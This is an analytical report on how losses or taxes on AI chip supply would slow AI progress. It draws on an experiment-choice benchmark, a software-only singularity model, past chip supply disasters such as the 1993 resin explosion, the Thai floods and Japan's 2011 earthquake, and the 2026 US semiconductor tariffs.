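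Developers with less compute have a stronger reason to use it well. The best new evidence on how much better they could use it comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which tests how well AI systems choose experiments. An AI proposed experiments on eight machine-learning problems and interpreted the results. A separate coding agent, the same in every run, carried out the experiments on a single chip, with up to 40 hours of chip time per attempt. At least two human experts attempted each problem under the same conditions, and the AI attempts were compared with the best human attempt.

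Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with compute as that standard, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The efficiency of the leading models has doubled every three months since December 2025. If that whole gain carried over to real AI research, the delay from a 10% cut in compute would fall from 35 days to about 16. Developers would lose the same share of their compute but would recover sooner because they would be advancing faster.

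It probably won't carry over in full. The quality of the final results has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. For four of the problems, Jaffe and Sherburn also ran a version that hid the scoring method, as real research often does, and the efficiency of the two models they tested roughly halved. The AI also didn't make up for a lack of compute by inventing new methods. Among 540 of its final submissions, none contained a component that was new to the research literature.

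Some of the efficiency comes from using more compute elsewhere. When an older model, Opus 5.0, had to think at length between experiments, it became 1.38 times as efficient with experimental compute, but the total cost rose by 53%. The confidence interval for that ratio, 0.86 to 2.18, includes 1, so there may have been no gain. Developers with plenty of chips can also run better experiments, so this isn't evidence that scarcity itself speeds up progress.

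China offers a more direct comparison. The AI Futures Project estimated in mid-2026 that the best Chinese models were about seven months behind the best American ones and that China had roughly 12% of the world's AI compute. If Chinese developers had 12% as much compute as the leaders, the proportional model would put them 23 months behind. Even if they had free access to the leaders' algorithms and lagged only in the size of their training runs, the gap should be about a year.

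So Chinese developers have done considerably better than the simple conversion predicts. Scarcity may have made them more efficient, but they can also learn from published research and from the leaders' models. A cut in global supply would probably be harder to make up for, because there would be nobody ahead to copy. The 12% is also a rough national estimate, and a comparison between individual companies might look quite different.

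Scarcity of compute may also slow the search for better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that algorithms for the first stage of training have improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. Some improvements help only with a lot of compute, so developers who lack it would gain little from finding them.

### A software-only singularity

The proportional model excludes a software-only singularity, a hypothetical runaway in which AI improves AI software fast enough that progress no longer depends on more chips. Better software makes AI more capable, and the more capable AI finds the next improvement sooner, even as improvements get harder to find. A shortage of research compute could still stop the runaway. In Whitfill and Wu's analysis, a runaway is implausible if the elasticity of substitution is below 1 and possible if it is above 1.

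Cunningham and colleagues estimated how strong this loop would have to be. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. From past data, they reckon that algorithms improve about as fast, in percentage terms, as research effort grows. They also estimate that multiplying effective compute by 2.7 adds about 6.5 points to the index. The loop sustains itself if

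1 × (research effort gained per point) × 6.5 > 1

which requires each point to raise research effort by about 15%. Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive in early 2026, after the index had risen by roughly 16 points since early 2025. Even taking the fourfold gain at face value, which Cunningham and colleagues think is too generous, that is only 9% per point.

The loop was therefore too weak to sustain itself over that period, but it seems to be getting stronger. In a note for METR (2026), two of the economists wrote that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Their calculation also left out improvements in the choice of experiments, which TasteVal measures. When Jaffe and Sherburn added these improvements, the loop became self-sustaining across most of the plausible range for a laboratory run entirely by AI. If a third of research spending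 still went to human researchers, the loop sustained itself only in the upper half of the range, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30% of spending.

Jaffe and Sherburn also put their result into the AI Futures Model, using Kokotajlo's assumptions. This raised the estimated chance that better research judgement alone would set off a runaway from 51% to 88%. It also moved the median date for superintelligence, AI much better than the best humans at nearly every mental task, from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that the recent trend will continue and that it applies to skills they didn't test, such as choosing which problems to work on.

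The amount of compute would still affect how fast a runaway goes and when it starts, since AI must first become good enough at research. The AI Futures Project now simulates the training of new models, partly to predict the effects of policies that reduce compute. Developers need a training run before they can benefit from most software improvements, and including this requirement made very fast runaways less likely in the simulation.

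The start date of a runaway would affect which policies have time to matter. If one were due to begin in late 2028, an earthquake that destroyed existing chip factories in 2027 could still delay it. A subsidy for a factory that opens in 2029 could not make it start sooner, although the extra chips might speed up what follows.

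## What past chip supply disruptions show

The last section described how an assumed loss of compute would delay AI. Past accidents and natural disasters show how large actual supply losses were and how long they lasted. The table lists five well-documented cases.

| Disruption | What stopped | Prices | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resin plant explosion, Japan, July 1993 | About 60% of world production of an epoxy resin for chip housings | Memory module up from $33 to $65–72 in about a week | Production resumed by December |
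| Taiwan earthquake, September 1999 | Power to 28 chip factories in Hsinchu | Memory chips above $20 after two days, then down to $10 | About 10 days |
| Japan earthquake, March 2011 | Renesas's main car-chip plant and makers of 25% of the world's silicon wafers | Memory contracts up just over 3% | Renesas: mass production after three months |
| Thai floods, October 2011 | At least 25% of world hard drive production | One-terabyte drive up 180% in a month | About a year |
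| Taiwan earthquake, April 2024 | Some chip production lines, briefly, for inspection | Memory makers suspended price quotes | Almost no effect on the quarter's output |

### When a factory loses an input

In 1993, an explosion hit a Sumitomo Chemical plant in Niihama, in western Japan. The plant made a kind of resin used in about 80% of chips, and memory prices doubled within days. Tech Monitor attributed the increase to panic, since large manufacturers had plenty of stock and other resin makers were running well below capacity. Small computer builders, who bought a few parts at a time, were the most exposed to the higher prices.

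A month later, a shortage looked more likely. Most companies had one or two months of resin left, according to an August report in Tech Monitor, and Sumitomo was having trouble finding another source. Estimates had put the restart at least six months away, but the plant was running again before the end of the year, soon enough to prevent a shortage, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Semiconductor Group Says Shortage of Chip Resins Averted*. Wakakura and Tamura's *Explosion of a DMSO recovery drum caused due to foreign material contamination* also attributes the limited damage to the quick restart. Memory prices had nonetheless doubled on fears of a shortage.

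In 1999 the missing input was electricity. TSMC (1999) announced on the morning of the earthquake that its buildings and its water and power distribution had withstood the shock, but the science park had no normal power. According to Semiconductor Digest, TSMC received a quarter of its usual electricity on day 3 and all of it on day 5. Its wafer output was 20% of normal on day 5 and 90% on day 8. On those figures it lost about six days of production, plus any wafers ruined in the machines. Even if every chip factory in the world stopped for six days, growth in compute would at first fall six days behind, and the delay would shrink as the stock grew.

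One newspaper had predicted that Taiwan's chip industry would need six months to recover from the earthquake. Memory prices halved once buyers saw the factories working again, but an analyst quoted in Tech Monitor gave equal weight to a shortage of other Taiwanese parts, such as chipsets. These parts cost far less than the memory, but the shortage led PC makers to build fewer PCs, so they needed less memory. The parts had been scarce since July, well before the earthquake.

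TSMC was better prepared for the April 2024 earthquake, Taiwan's strongest in 25 years, than for the one in 1999, when few Taiwanese chipmakers had bolted their machines to the floor. TSMC had since anchored its equipment, installed an early-warning system and added dampers that cut the shaking of its buildings by 15–20%, according to Fortune (2024). The plant in southern Taiwan that made Nvidia's chips didn't evacuate its staff, though it stopped some machines for inspection. Neither Samsung nor SK Hynix makes memory in Taiwan, but I-Connect007's *Minimal Initial Damage to DRAM and Foundry Production Lines Following Major Earthquake* reported that both suspended their price quotes.

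Other recent losses of inputs mostly followed the same course. During Taiwan's drought in 2021, the government stopped irrigating large areas of farmland, and TSMC trucked in water and kept producing. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, two Ukrainian companies stopped making neon, a gas that chip factories need for some of their lithography lasers. They had supplied about half of the world's chip-grade neon, and its price rose several-fold. The big chipmakers kept running because they had built up stocks and found other suppliers after a price spike in 2014. In September 2024, Hurricane Helene flooded Spruce Pine, North Carolina, which supplies most of the very pure quartz for the crucibles in which wafer makers melt silicon. The quartz producers restarted within weeks.

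The Texas freeze of February 2021 did more damage. Austin's power utility cut off Samsung's chip plant for several days to save electricity for homes, and the plant needed about six weeks to return to normal. A chip plant can therefore lose much more production than it would have made during the blackout.

### When the factory itself is damaged

The 2011 earthquake in Japan stopped eight factories belonging to Renesas, a large maker of chips for cars. Two weeks later seven were restarting, and Renesas reported that only the Naka plant was still shut because of damage. Carmakers and electronics companies sent 2,500 engineers, who worked with Renesas staff around the clock for nearly a month. According to WardsAuto, trial production began by April 25, mass production by June 6, and shipments to customers in August.

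Renesas expected its finished and half-finished chips to cover about 70% of the orders due by the end of May, according to a statement published by Evertiq. It tried to move production of the rest to other plants, but customers had to approve those plants first. Toyota needed half a year to recover.

The same earthquake also shows that the damage from a supply disruption depends heavily on whether buyers can find a substitute. WardsAuto compares Mitsubishi Chemical's complex at Kashima with Merck's plant at Iwaki. The Kashima complex made the base materials for dozens of car parts, and analysts feared severe disruption, but carmakers found other sources. The Iwaki plant made a much less important product, a pigment for pearl-effect paint, but it was the only source, and its closure until early May caused carmakers serious trouble.

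After the 2011 earthquake in Japan, companies making a quarter of the world's silicon wafers suffered heavy damage and suspended production, SEMI reports. Yet *Updated DRAM/NAND Price Data After Japan Quake (MU, SNDK)* (Ogg, 2011) shows that memory contract prices rose only slightly in the second half of March. One reason may be that the electronics supply chain held an estimated 80-plus days of component stocks at the time (eWeek).

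It had only 28 days of finished hard drives when the Thai floods began seven months later. The same estimate put the restart at least 56 days away. A rough rule is

weeks without supply = weeks to restart − weeks of stock

so buyers faced at least four weeks without drives from the flooded plants. Other suppliers can fill part of the gap, as the other resin makers could have done in 1993. In Thailand the water reached all the local factories of both Western Digital and Toshiba, according to mrb, in *1TB Hard Drive Prices up 180% in a Month*, while their rival Seagate escaped more lightly.

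Western Digital restarted production after 46 days, which *Crisis management* attributes partly to its ample cash and support from others. The whole industry took about a year to recover fully. PC makers bought fewer processors because PCs need drives to work, and Intel reported lower sales as a result, according to TWICE.

Manufacturers first restored the supply of drives for servers and storage systems, which earned higher margins, though the market research firm IDC estimated that these drives made up only 7–8% of world production. This supports the earlier claim that the buyers who pay most suffer least in a shortage. AI companies have this advantage today for ordinary chips, but not for high-bandwidth memory, because they already buy nearly all of it.

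### The shortage of 2020 to 2023

The longest shortage began with a drop in orders rather than damage to a factory. In the spring of 2020, carmakers cancelled chip orders because they expected the pandemic to cut car sales for a long time. People working from home bought more electronics, and chipmakers gave the carmakers' production capacity to other customers. When car sales recovered, the chip factories were already full.

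The Texas freeze came at that point, and a fire at Renesas's Naka plant followed in March 2021. The plant took about three months to return to full capacity. Stocks were already low and nobody could increase production, so both losses directly reduced the supply of chips to carmakers. Some car chips stayed scarce into 2023.

Toyota coped better than its rivals at first. After 2011 it had drawn up a list of about 1,500 parts for which it needed alternatives, according to Bloomberg Businessweek. But these preparations only delayed the disruption by some months, and Toyota too cut production sharply in September 2021.

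Renesas also recovered faster from a later earthquake. In March 2022 the Naka plant lost two to three weeks of production, according to SemiMedia's *Renesas Naka factory loses 2-3 weeks of capacity due to earthquake* (2022), compared with three months in 2011. The shaking was weaker in 2022, so better protection explains only part of the difference.

### How losses spread from firm to firm

Economists can estimate an average effect across many disasters, whereas journalists and historians choose which ones to write about. *Input Specificity and the Propagation of Idiosyncratic Shocks in Production Networks* (Barrot and Sauvagnat, 2016) studies 41 major American natural disasters between 1978 and 2013. It compares the sales growth of listed companies that had a supplier based in an affected county with that of companies whose suppliers had escaped. It leaves out suppliers and customers based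 within 300 miles of each other, to avoid counting the disaster's direct effects on customers.

The customers' sales growth fell by 2 to 3 percentage points, from an average of about 10%, which is a lot given that such suppliers accounted for only about 2.5% of the customers' production costs. The fall was 3 to 5 points when the supplier made something specific, which Barrot and Sauvagnat measured by whether its industry made differentiated goods, how much it spent on research and how many patents it held. When the supplier made standard goods, the effect was mostly too small to distinguish from zero. So losing a cheap input can do a lot of damage if customers can't replace it, as the theory predicts.

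The largest fall came about a year after the disaster. Growth then returned to normal but didn't rise above it, so customers never made up the lost sales. Customers lost $2.40 in sales for each dollar of sales that suppliers lost.

These numbers may overstate the loss to an industry as a whole. If one computer maker can't get a part and its rival sells more computers instead, the first company's sales fall but total output may hardly change. Rival AI chip designers are less able to make up for each other's shortfalls, because they all depend on TSMC and the same three memory makers.

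*The Effect of Supply Base Diversification on the Propagation of Shocks* (Bahal, Jenkins and Lenzo, 2022) found that companies suffered less from supply shocks when they bought from many suppliers or regions. A later version (Bahal, Jenkins and Lenzo, 2025), covering 52 disasters up to 2017, again put the average fall in customers' sales growth at about three percentage points. This confirms the earlier estimate, but it is not a fully independent test because both versions use the same kind of data on listed companies.

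Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues (2020) studied the 2011 earthquake using records covering about half of all Japanese firms, including small ones. They grouped firms outside the disaster area by how many supply links separated them from a firm inside it, and compared the closer groups with firms at least five links away. In the following year, sales growth was 3.8 percentage points lower for direct customers of firms in the disaster area, 2.8 points lower for those customers' customers, and 3.1 points lower for direct suppliers.

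The earthquake also damaged power stations, so power cuts could have produced a similar pattern. But Carvalho and colleagues found the same pattern in western Japan, where the grid runs at a different frequency from the eastern one and had kept its normal supply. A larger doubt is that firms with several plants may have had some in the disaster area. Among firms with a single plant, the effect on direct customers was 2.3 points.

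The four prefectures worst hit by Japan's 2011 earthquake and tsunami produced only 4.6% of the country's output. In the economic model that Carvalho and colleagues fitted to the data, the disaster lowered national growth by 0.47 percentage points. Without supply links between the disaster area and the rest of the country, the reduction would have been only 0.21 points, so more than half of the modelled damage came through those links.

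The two studies differ somewhat on how easily firms replace a lost input. Barrot and Sauvagnat's results fit a model in which one supplier's product is a poor substitute for another's, whereas Carvalho and colleagues estimate that inputs can replace each other moderately well. This may be because Barrot and Sauvagnat used quarterly sales of large American companies, while the Japanese data are annual, and firms have more time to adjust over a year than over a quarter. In an early version of their paper, Carvalho and colleagues found that firms with partners in the disaster area tended to form new business links.

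The American estimate for specific inputs is probably the better guide for a chip that only one company can make, though it averages over suppliers that are much easier to replace than TSMC. Customers also may not see the problem coming. *Predicting the Financial Impact of Supply Chain Risk* (Hur and Samtani, 2026) cites a survey in which most companies understood the risks only among their direct suppliers.

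### Long-run growth and overbuilding

None of these disruptions clearly slowed the long-run growth of computing. According to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan, the world chip market grew by 30% a year from 1993 to 1996, despite the 1993 explosion at a resin plant.

The Thai floods are the disruption most likely to have had a lasting effect. Annual shipments of hard drives recovered quickly but then settled below their earlier level, according to ERIA, a research institute for East Asia. However, weak PC sales and the shift from hard drives to flash memory are at least as likely to have caused the drop. The figures also count drives rather than storage capacity, and newer drives held more data.

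A real effect could easily be too small to see. If a quarter of production stops for three months, the industry loses about 6% of a year's output. If computing power doubles every two years, a 6% shortfall is a delay of about two months, which is too short to see on a chart covering decades. The shortage of 2020 to 2023 also falls within METR's record of AI time horizons, but that record includes too few models from those years to detect a delay of a month or two.

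Shortages might increase the supply of compute later. High prices encourage manufacturers to build factories, and worried buyers order more chips than they need, which makes demand look stronger than it is. If enough factories open at once, the market ends up with more chips than it would have had without the shortage.

The history of memory chips gives this idea some support. Memory prices collapsed in 1996 after several years of heavy factory construction. The PC boom explains that construction much better than the resin explosion, whose effect on prices lasted only months. A similar cycle followed the pandemic. Chipmakers expanded in 2021 and 2022, demand for phones and PCs then fell, and memory makers lost so much money in 2023 that they cut production and investment. The pandemic chip shortage also helped win support for the American CHIPS Act of 2022, which subsidizes new factories.

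After the Thai floods, though, high prices didn't lead to overbuilding. Supply Chain HQ's *Hard disk drive prices will remain high until 2014* (2012) forecast that drives would stay expensive for about two years after the floods, even though production would recover within one. It attributed this to mergers that had left buyers with fewer drive makers. High-bandwidth memory also has only three makers, so a shortage there could raise profits for a long time without causing a glut.

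Overbuilding seems to follow long shortages caused by strong demand, and there is little sign of it after short disasters. A price rise that lasts ten days or even five months can't justify a factory that takes years to build. Gluts don't last either. The investment cuts of 2023 left the industry with less new memory capacity when AI demand surged, so they probably contributed to the present shortage.

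### How far the record applies to AI chips

Lists of past disruptions over-represent the ones that frightened people. Hardly anyone now mentions the magnitude 6.8 earthquake that hit Taiwan on March 31, 2002. DRAMeXchange's *Stop falling on Spot* (2002) forecast that most of the island's memory makers would be back to normal within a week. After another earthquake in December 2025, spare capacity and stocks kept the effect on quarterly output negligible, according to TrendForce's *Dec. 27 Taiwan Quake*. Including all such cases in the table would make the typical disruption look even milder.

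The record is much less informative about extreme events. Nothing since 1993 has stopped most of the world's advanced chip production for months, but 33 years without such an event rule out only an annual chance above about 9%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The record includes nothing like a war over Taiwan, and its closest precedent for the 2026 closure of the Strait of Hormuz is the loss of Ukrainian neon.

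Conditions have also changed since most of these cases. AnandTech's *Impact of Taiwanese Earthquake on DRAM Output to be Negligible in Q2* gave ample memory stocks and weak demand as reasons why prices should settle quickly in 2024. Neither applies in late 2026, when memory makers have sold their output in advance. The 2024 earthquake also spared high-bandwidth memory production, because the plants were in South Korea and Japan.

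Other steps have few or no alternative suppliers. Taiwan makes 92% of the world's leading-edge logic chips, by the estimate Akimitsu uses, and TSMC also dominates advanced packaging. Serious damage to TSMC's packaging plants would resemble Naka in 2011 far more than Hsinchu in 1999, because there would be machines to repair, little stock and few approved alternatives. If those plants stopped for three months and could not make up the lost output, the last section's arithmetic gives a delay of about 80 days at first and 25 days a year later, assuming compute triples each year.

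## What cost studies and past trade disputes show about tariffs

The disasters in the last section cut off supplies suddenly, and most ended within months. A tariff, or tax on imports, leaves chips available but makes them more expensive for as long as it lasts. The United States has taxed some imported AI chips since January 2026 and has threatened to tax many more. American data centers get most of their AI chips from abroad, so a broad tariff could make the centers much more expensive to build. Exemptions have kept the effect small so far.

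### The chip tariff of January 2026

President Trump imposed the tariff under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act, which lets a president restrict imports that threaten national security. The Federal Register's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026) sets the rate at 25% and applies it only to chips in two narrow bands of performance and to products containing them. A chip's performance score is the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The first band runs from 14,000 to 17,500 and the second from 20,800 to 21,100, and each also has limits on memory speed. Nvidia's H200 does about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800 and falls in the first band. Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Proclamation invoking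 Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act* also names AMD's MI325X. Nvidia's newer chips are too fast for either band, so importers don't pay the tariff on them.

A chip in one of the bands is still exempt if it is imported for an American data center, which the proclamation defines as one needing more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI. Chips for research, repairs, startups, consumer products, civilian industry and the public sector are exempt too. The law firm White & Case concludes in *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* that the tariff falls on chips not intended for use in the United States. Under the proclamation, importers also cannot claim the refund normally available on goods they re-export. In practice, the tariff therefore falls mostly on chips that pass through the country on their way to foreign customers.

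*Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that the United States imported $143.2 billion of computer processing units in the first half of 2026 and collected hardly any of this tariff on them. Hsiao attributes the low collections to the data center exemption. The performance bands also matter, because if Trump ended the exemption but kept the bands, the newest chips would still not be taxed.

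The proclamation also describes a second phase, in which a broader tariff at a "significant" rate would follow trade negotiations. Companies that invest in American chip production could qualify for a lower rate. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had until July 1 to report to Trump on the market for data center chips, but Stan (2026) noted in *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* that the government had published no review by late August. In early September, Lutnick said that a broad tariff was coming and would exempt companies committing to American manufacturing, according to Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*.

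In early December 2026 the second phase was still only a threat, though a larger one. *Samsung, SK caught in US chip tariff crossfire* (Lee, 2026) reports that after a groundbreaking ceremony for TSMC's expansion in Arizona, Trump spoke of tariffs of up to 300%, depending on the industry, for companies without American factories.

The administration is preparing other tariffs under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, a law against unfair trade practices. In February the Supreme Court struck down some of Trump's earlier tariffs. Reuters' *US proposes tariffs over excess production* (2026) reported that the tariffs proposed in November cover 14 economies, are capped at 15% for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, and would not take effect before a hearing on January 25. Mexico is not among the 14 because the investigation of its trade practices is still under way.

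These proposals would exempt most AI hardware too. The draft for Taiwan exempts servers, processors, memory and network equipment, according to 羅 (2026) in *301草案細節曝光 AI伺服器擬豁免*. Power supplies, batteries and fans are exempt only if they are for civil aircraft. A complete AI server would enter free of the new tariff, but a server power supply shipped separately would not. The draft for South Korea also exempts chips and IT equipment, according to 안 (2026) in the newspaper *Electronic Times*.

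### What a wider tariff would add to costs

If the exemptions ended, the extra cost would depend mainly on how much of a data center's budget goes to chips. CSIS's *The Impact of Tariffs on the AI Data Center Buildout* estimates that chips take about 54 cents of each dollar. Servers take 52 cents, and chips make up 81–87% of their value, so chips in servers account for about 45 cents. Chips in storage equipment add another 9 cents.

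CSIS expects the United States to spend $2.7 trillion on data centers by 2030, including about $1.44 trillion on chips. In its broadest scenario, a 100% tariff on all imported chips and all products containing them adds $1.44 trillion, or 53%, to the cost. But the same scenario assumes that the United States imports only 60% of the chips it uses. A 100% tariff on 60% of the chips would add

0.6 × $1.44 trillion = $0.86 trillion

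or 32%. The published figure is correct only if every chip comes from abroad. That may not be far off for data centers, since the 60% is an average for chips of all kinds and the United States imports more than 95% of its servers. A reasonable range for a 100% tariff is therefore $0.86–1.44 trillion. At 25%, the range is $0.22–0.36 trillion, or 8–13% of the cost of the data centers.

CSIS also considered narrower tariffs. Exempting chips but taxing servers would reduce the burden by only about 20%, because about 80% of the chips that enter the United States are inside other products. Exempting Taiwan would help much more. CSIS estimates that a tariff would then apply to 15.8% of data center chips, but its calculation raises the cost of chips by 31.6%, twice that figure, which produces an extra cost of $379 billion. Using 15.8% gives about $190 billion.

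In the last scenario, companies that have factories in the United States, or plan to build them, pay no tariff, and CSIS expects the added cost to be minimal. So few companies supply AI chips that a handful of exemptions covers most of the market. TSMC makes nearly all the processors and is building in Arizona, while Nvidia, Google, Amazon and Microsoft have all committed to American manufacturing. A 100% tariff with these exemptions could raise less money than a 10% tariff on every company.

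Memory makers' position is less certain. SK Hynix is building a $4 billion plant in Indiana to package high-bandwidth memory, with mass production due in the second half of 2029, but Lee reports that the company remains under pressure to invest more. The rules could also exclude companies that only build data centers. *Section 232 Semiconductor Tariffs Could Undermine US Economic Growth* (2026), from the Washington think tank ITIF, asks who would qualify and argues that companies investing in AI infrastructure should.

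Existing tariffs on metals affect data center buildings more than the computers inside them. The administration raised the rates on steel, aluminium and copper to 50% in 2025 but excluded AI processor boards and server racks in April 2026. According to CSIS, the computing equipment that makes up about 64% of a data center's cost is now free of these tariffs, while structural steel and cooling units are the most exposed. CSIS warns that the worst case could add hundreds of billions of dollars to total costs. Even $200 billion would raise the cost of buildings, power equipment and cooling by more than a fifth, since CSIS forecasts about $0.9 trillion for everything except computing equipment.

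### How much construction a tariff would stop

Higher costs reduce the supply of compute only if companies respond by building less. The most detailed estimate of that response comes from the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta. These companies would pay much of the tariff, so CCIA has an interest in showing that the tariff would do great damage. CCIA also funded the CSIS brief.

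In October 2026, CCIA's *Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers* (2026) estimated that a 25% tariff on chips and servers would put about $900 billion of American data center investment at risk between 2027 and 2031. The estimate updates a model from June, which CCIA's *Applying Semiconductor Tariffs to Data Centers Would Cost the U.S. $90 Billion* (2026) explains step by step. Computing equipment makes up 78% of spending on data centers, and the United States imports about 80% of it. The tariff therefore works as a tax on construction of

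78% × 80% × 25% = 15.6%

This is higher than the 8–13% derived from CSIS's figures, mainly because CCIA applies the tariff to whole servers, while CSIS counts only the chips in them. CCIA then assumes that different builders would cancel, postpone or move different shares of their plans.

| Type of builder | Share of construction | Share of plans lost | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
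| Large cloud companies using their own cash | 60% | 10% | 6 points |
| Developers and AI companies that rely on debt | 30% | 40% | 12 points |
| Other businesses and projects that could easily move abroad | 10% | 20% | 2 points |
| All builders | 100% | | 20% |

If a 15.6% increase in cost cuts construction by 20%, the elasticity is −20 / 15.6, or about −1.3. A company with a fixed budget can buy 13.5% less (1 − 1/1.156) when everything costs 15.6% more. Because 20% is a larger drop, CCIA's figures imply that the average builder also cuts its budget.

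The shares in the table are CCIA's judgements, and the largest is the hardest to defend. CCIA argues that developers who rely on debt typically expect to earn 11–19% a year on their own money, and that a 15.6% rise in costs would use up nearly all of that. But the tariff raises construction costs once, whereas the return comes every year. A project that would have earned 15% a year on its total cost would still earn about 13% (15 / 1.156). Debt makes the owners' loss larger, so some projects would fail, but the calculation does not support the 40% figure.

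CCIA's estimates for smaller tariffs also fit this argument poorly. If developers can absorb most of a cost increase before their projects fail, a small tax should stop less construction per percentage point than a large one. But CCIA expects a 10% tariff, equivalent to a 6.2% tax on construction, to stop about 10% of construction, which is an elasticity of −1.6.

The October estimate implies about $4.5 trillion of planned investment if CCIA still expects to lose 20%. The loss changes a good deal with other elasticities:

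| Elasticity | Share of investment lost | Investment lost, 2027–2031 |
|---|---|---|
| −1.3 (CCIA) | 20% | $900 billion |
| −0.5 | 7.8% | $350 billion |
| −0.25 | 3.9% | $175 billion |

An elasticity around −0.5 seems more plausible for the largest companies. CCIA's assumption for them works out at about −0.6, and higher memory prices have not stopped them from buying. CCIA also reports that the average value of a processing unit imported from Mexico rose three and a half times between 2019 and 2025, while the number of units fell by only 9%. But buyers were paying for much better machines, so these figures don't cleanly measure elasticity.

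ITIF's *Economic Consequences of Section 232 Tariffs on Semiconductor Imports* estimates that a 25% tariff would reduce American consumption of information and communications products by 26%, an elasticity of about −1. But ITIF puts that reduction at $12.5 billion, so it must have assumed only about $48 billion of purchases to begin with. That is a third of what the United States spent on imported processing units in six months of 2026, and the estimate is of little use for predicting how AI companies would respond.

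### What happened after the tariffs of 2025

In April 2025 Trump announced tariffs on almost every trading partner, including 32% on Taiwan. The tariffs exempted chips shipped on their own but initially applied to the boards and servers that contain AI chips. One person quoted by Fortune (2025) expected cost increases of up to 30% to considerably weaken data center investment. An analyst in the same article disagreed because the AI buildout was so important to companies such as Google, Amazon and Microsoft.

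Patel, Ontiveros and Zhou (2025), in *Tariff Armageddon*, examined how customs rules treat the parts of an AI server and found that companies could avoid most of the tariff by assembling servers in Mexico. Under the North American trade agreement, servers and their main boards that arrive from Mexico count as North American and enter the United States tariff-free, even if their chips come from Taiwan. Power, cooling and cable parts inside the rack might not qualify, but they made up less than 8% of the cost of an Nvidia GB200 system.

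Patel and colleagues expected data center construction costs to rise by a mid-to-high single-digit percentage. The total cost of owning and running a cloud service built on AI chips would probably rise by less than 2%, since construction is only part of it. They worried more that tariffs would alarm investors and raise borrowing costs, which could temporarily slow construction. The day after their analysis appeared, the administration exempted computers and servers, so the route through Mexico became less important.

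No lasting slowdown followed. American imports of data processing machines and related equipment totaled $127 billion in 2024, 73% more than in 2023. In the first half of 2026, imports of processing units alone exceeded that full-year total. Higher prices account for part of the increase, but Nvidia's sales and the chip designers' spending on components also grew rapidly over this period.

The pessimistic forecasts were wrong about the outcome, mainly because the expected tariffs never applied to most AI hardware. The episode is good evidence that governments and companies find ways to protect a large investment boom, but much weaker evidence that companies would keep building at the same pace if they had to pay the tariffs.

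### Compute lost and compute moved abroad

CCIA counts an American project as lost if its owner builds it in Canada, Ireland or the Gulf instead. The United States loses the investment, but the compute still gets built, and an American developer can often train the same model in a data center abroad. An estimate of the effect on AI timelines has to exclude these relocated projects from the losses.

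The table uses the delay formula from the section on AI models. Its figures are based on three assumptions: American data centers would take three-quarters of the world's new AI compute, compute triples each year, and the tariff lasts long enough to reduce the whole stock of compute by the same proportion as new investment.

| Elasticity | American compute lost | Delay if none of it moves abroad | Delay if half moves | Delay if all moves |
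|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.3 (CCIA) | 20% | 54 days | 26 days | None |
| −0.5 | 7.8% | 20 days | 10 days | None |
| −0.25 | 3.9% | 10 days | 5 days | None |

The right-hand side of the table is the better guide to the next year or two. While chips are scarce, foreign buyers would buy most of the chips that American buyers gave up, at a slightly lower price. Some chips might sit unused until buildings and power were available abroad, and American export controls would stop some buyers from getting them, but few would remain unused for long.

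Over several years, lower profits could still lead chipmakers to build fewer factories. The effect is probably small now, since TSMC has wide margins and has been investing heavily despite two years of tariff threats.

The threat of a tariff may affect world supply more than the tariff itself, by changing where companies build factories. CSIS reports that an American chip factory takes over three years on average from permit application to first production, about a year and a half longer than one in Taiwan. TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, has said that making a chip in Arizona costs 50% more than in Taiwan. A tariff that moves a factory from Taiwan to Arizona therefore delays its chips, but one that leads TSMC to build an extra factory adds to world supply.

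Trade restrictions can also stop factories from being built or expanded in both the country that imposes them and the country they target. Solidigm, an American subsidiary of SK Hynix, planned to spend about $45 billion on two plants in New York State for flash memory, which data centers use for storage, and to fund them partly with profits from an expanded factory in Dalian, China. The US government has not granted the export licences for the Dalian equipment, and Solidigm has now scrapped the New York plants, according to Lee. This is a result of export controls more than tariffs, and SK Hynix may still build the capacity elsewhere.

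### The semiconductor agreement of 1986

An earlier dispute between the United States and Japan shows what can happen when trade policy restricts chip production itself. Prices for DRAM, the working memory of computers, collapsed in 1985. Intel and most other American producers left the DRAM market, and the rest accused Japanese companies of selling below cost. The American chip industry also filed a complaint under Section 301, the same law the administration is using now.

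In 1986 the American and Japanese governments reached an agreement on chips. The US Commerce Department set a minimum US price for each Japanese company's chips, based on that company's production costs. Japan also promised to monitor the prices of chips it exported to other countries. In a side letter, it acknowledged the American industry's hope that foreign companies would supply more than 20% of the Japanese chip market within five years.

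At first, chips became more expensive in the United States than in Asia, so traders could buy them in Asia and resell them, and computer makers had a reason to assemble their circuit boards there. The US government accused Japan of breaking the agreement, and in April 1987 President Reagan imposed 100% tariffs on about $300 million of Japanese goods, including some computers, televisions and power tools. As it does now, the government protected an important industry from its own tariffs by leaving out memory chips, which American computer makers needed.

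The Japanese trade ministry had meanwhile pressed companies to produce less memory. Demand for computers then recovered, and in 1988 the most common type of memory chip cost at least twice as much on the open market as it had a year earlier. It's hard to say how much of the increase was due to the agreement, because market prices were by then well above the official minimum and chipmakers were also struggling to move to a new generation of memory. But Japanese companies made most of the world's DRAM, so when they cut production, other suppliers could not quickly replace the lost output.

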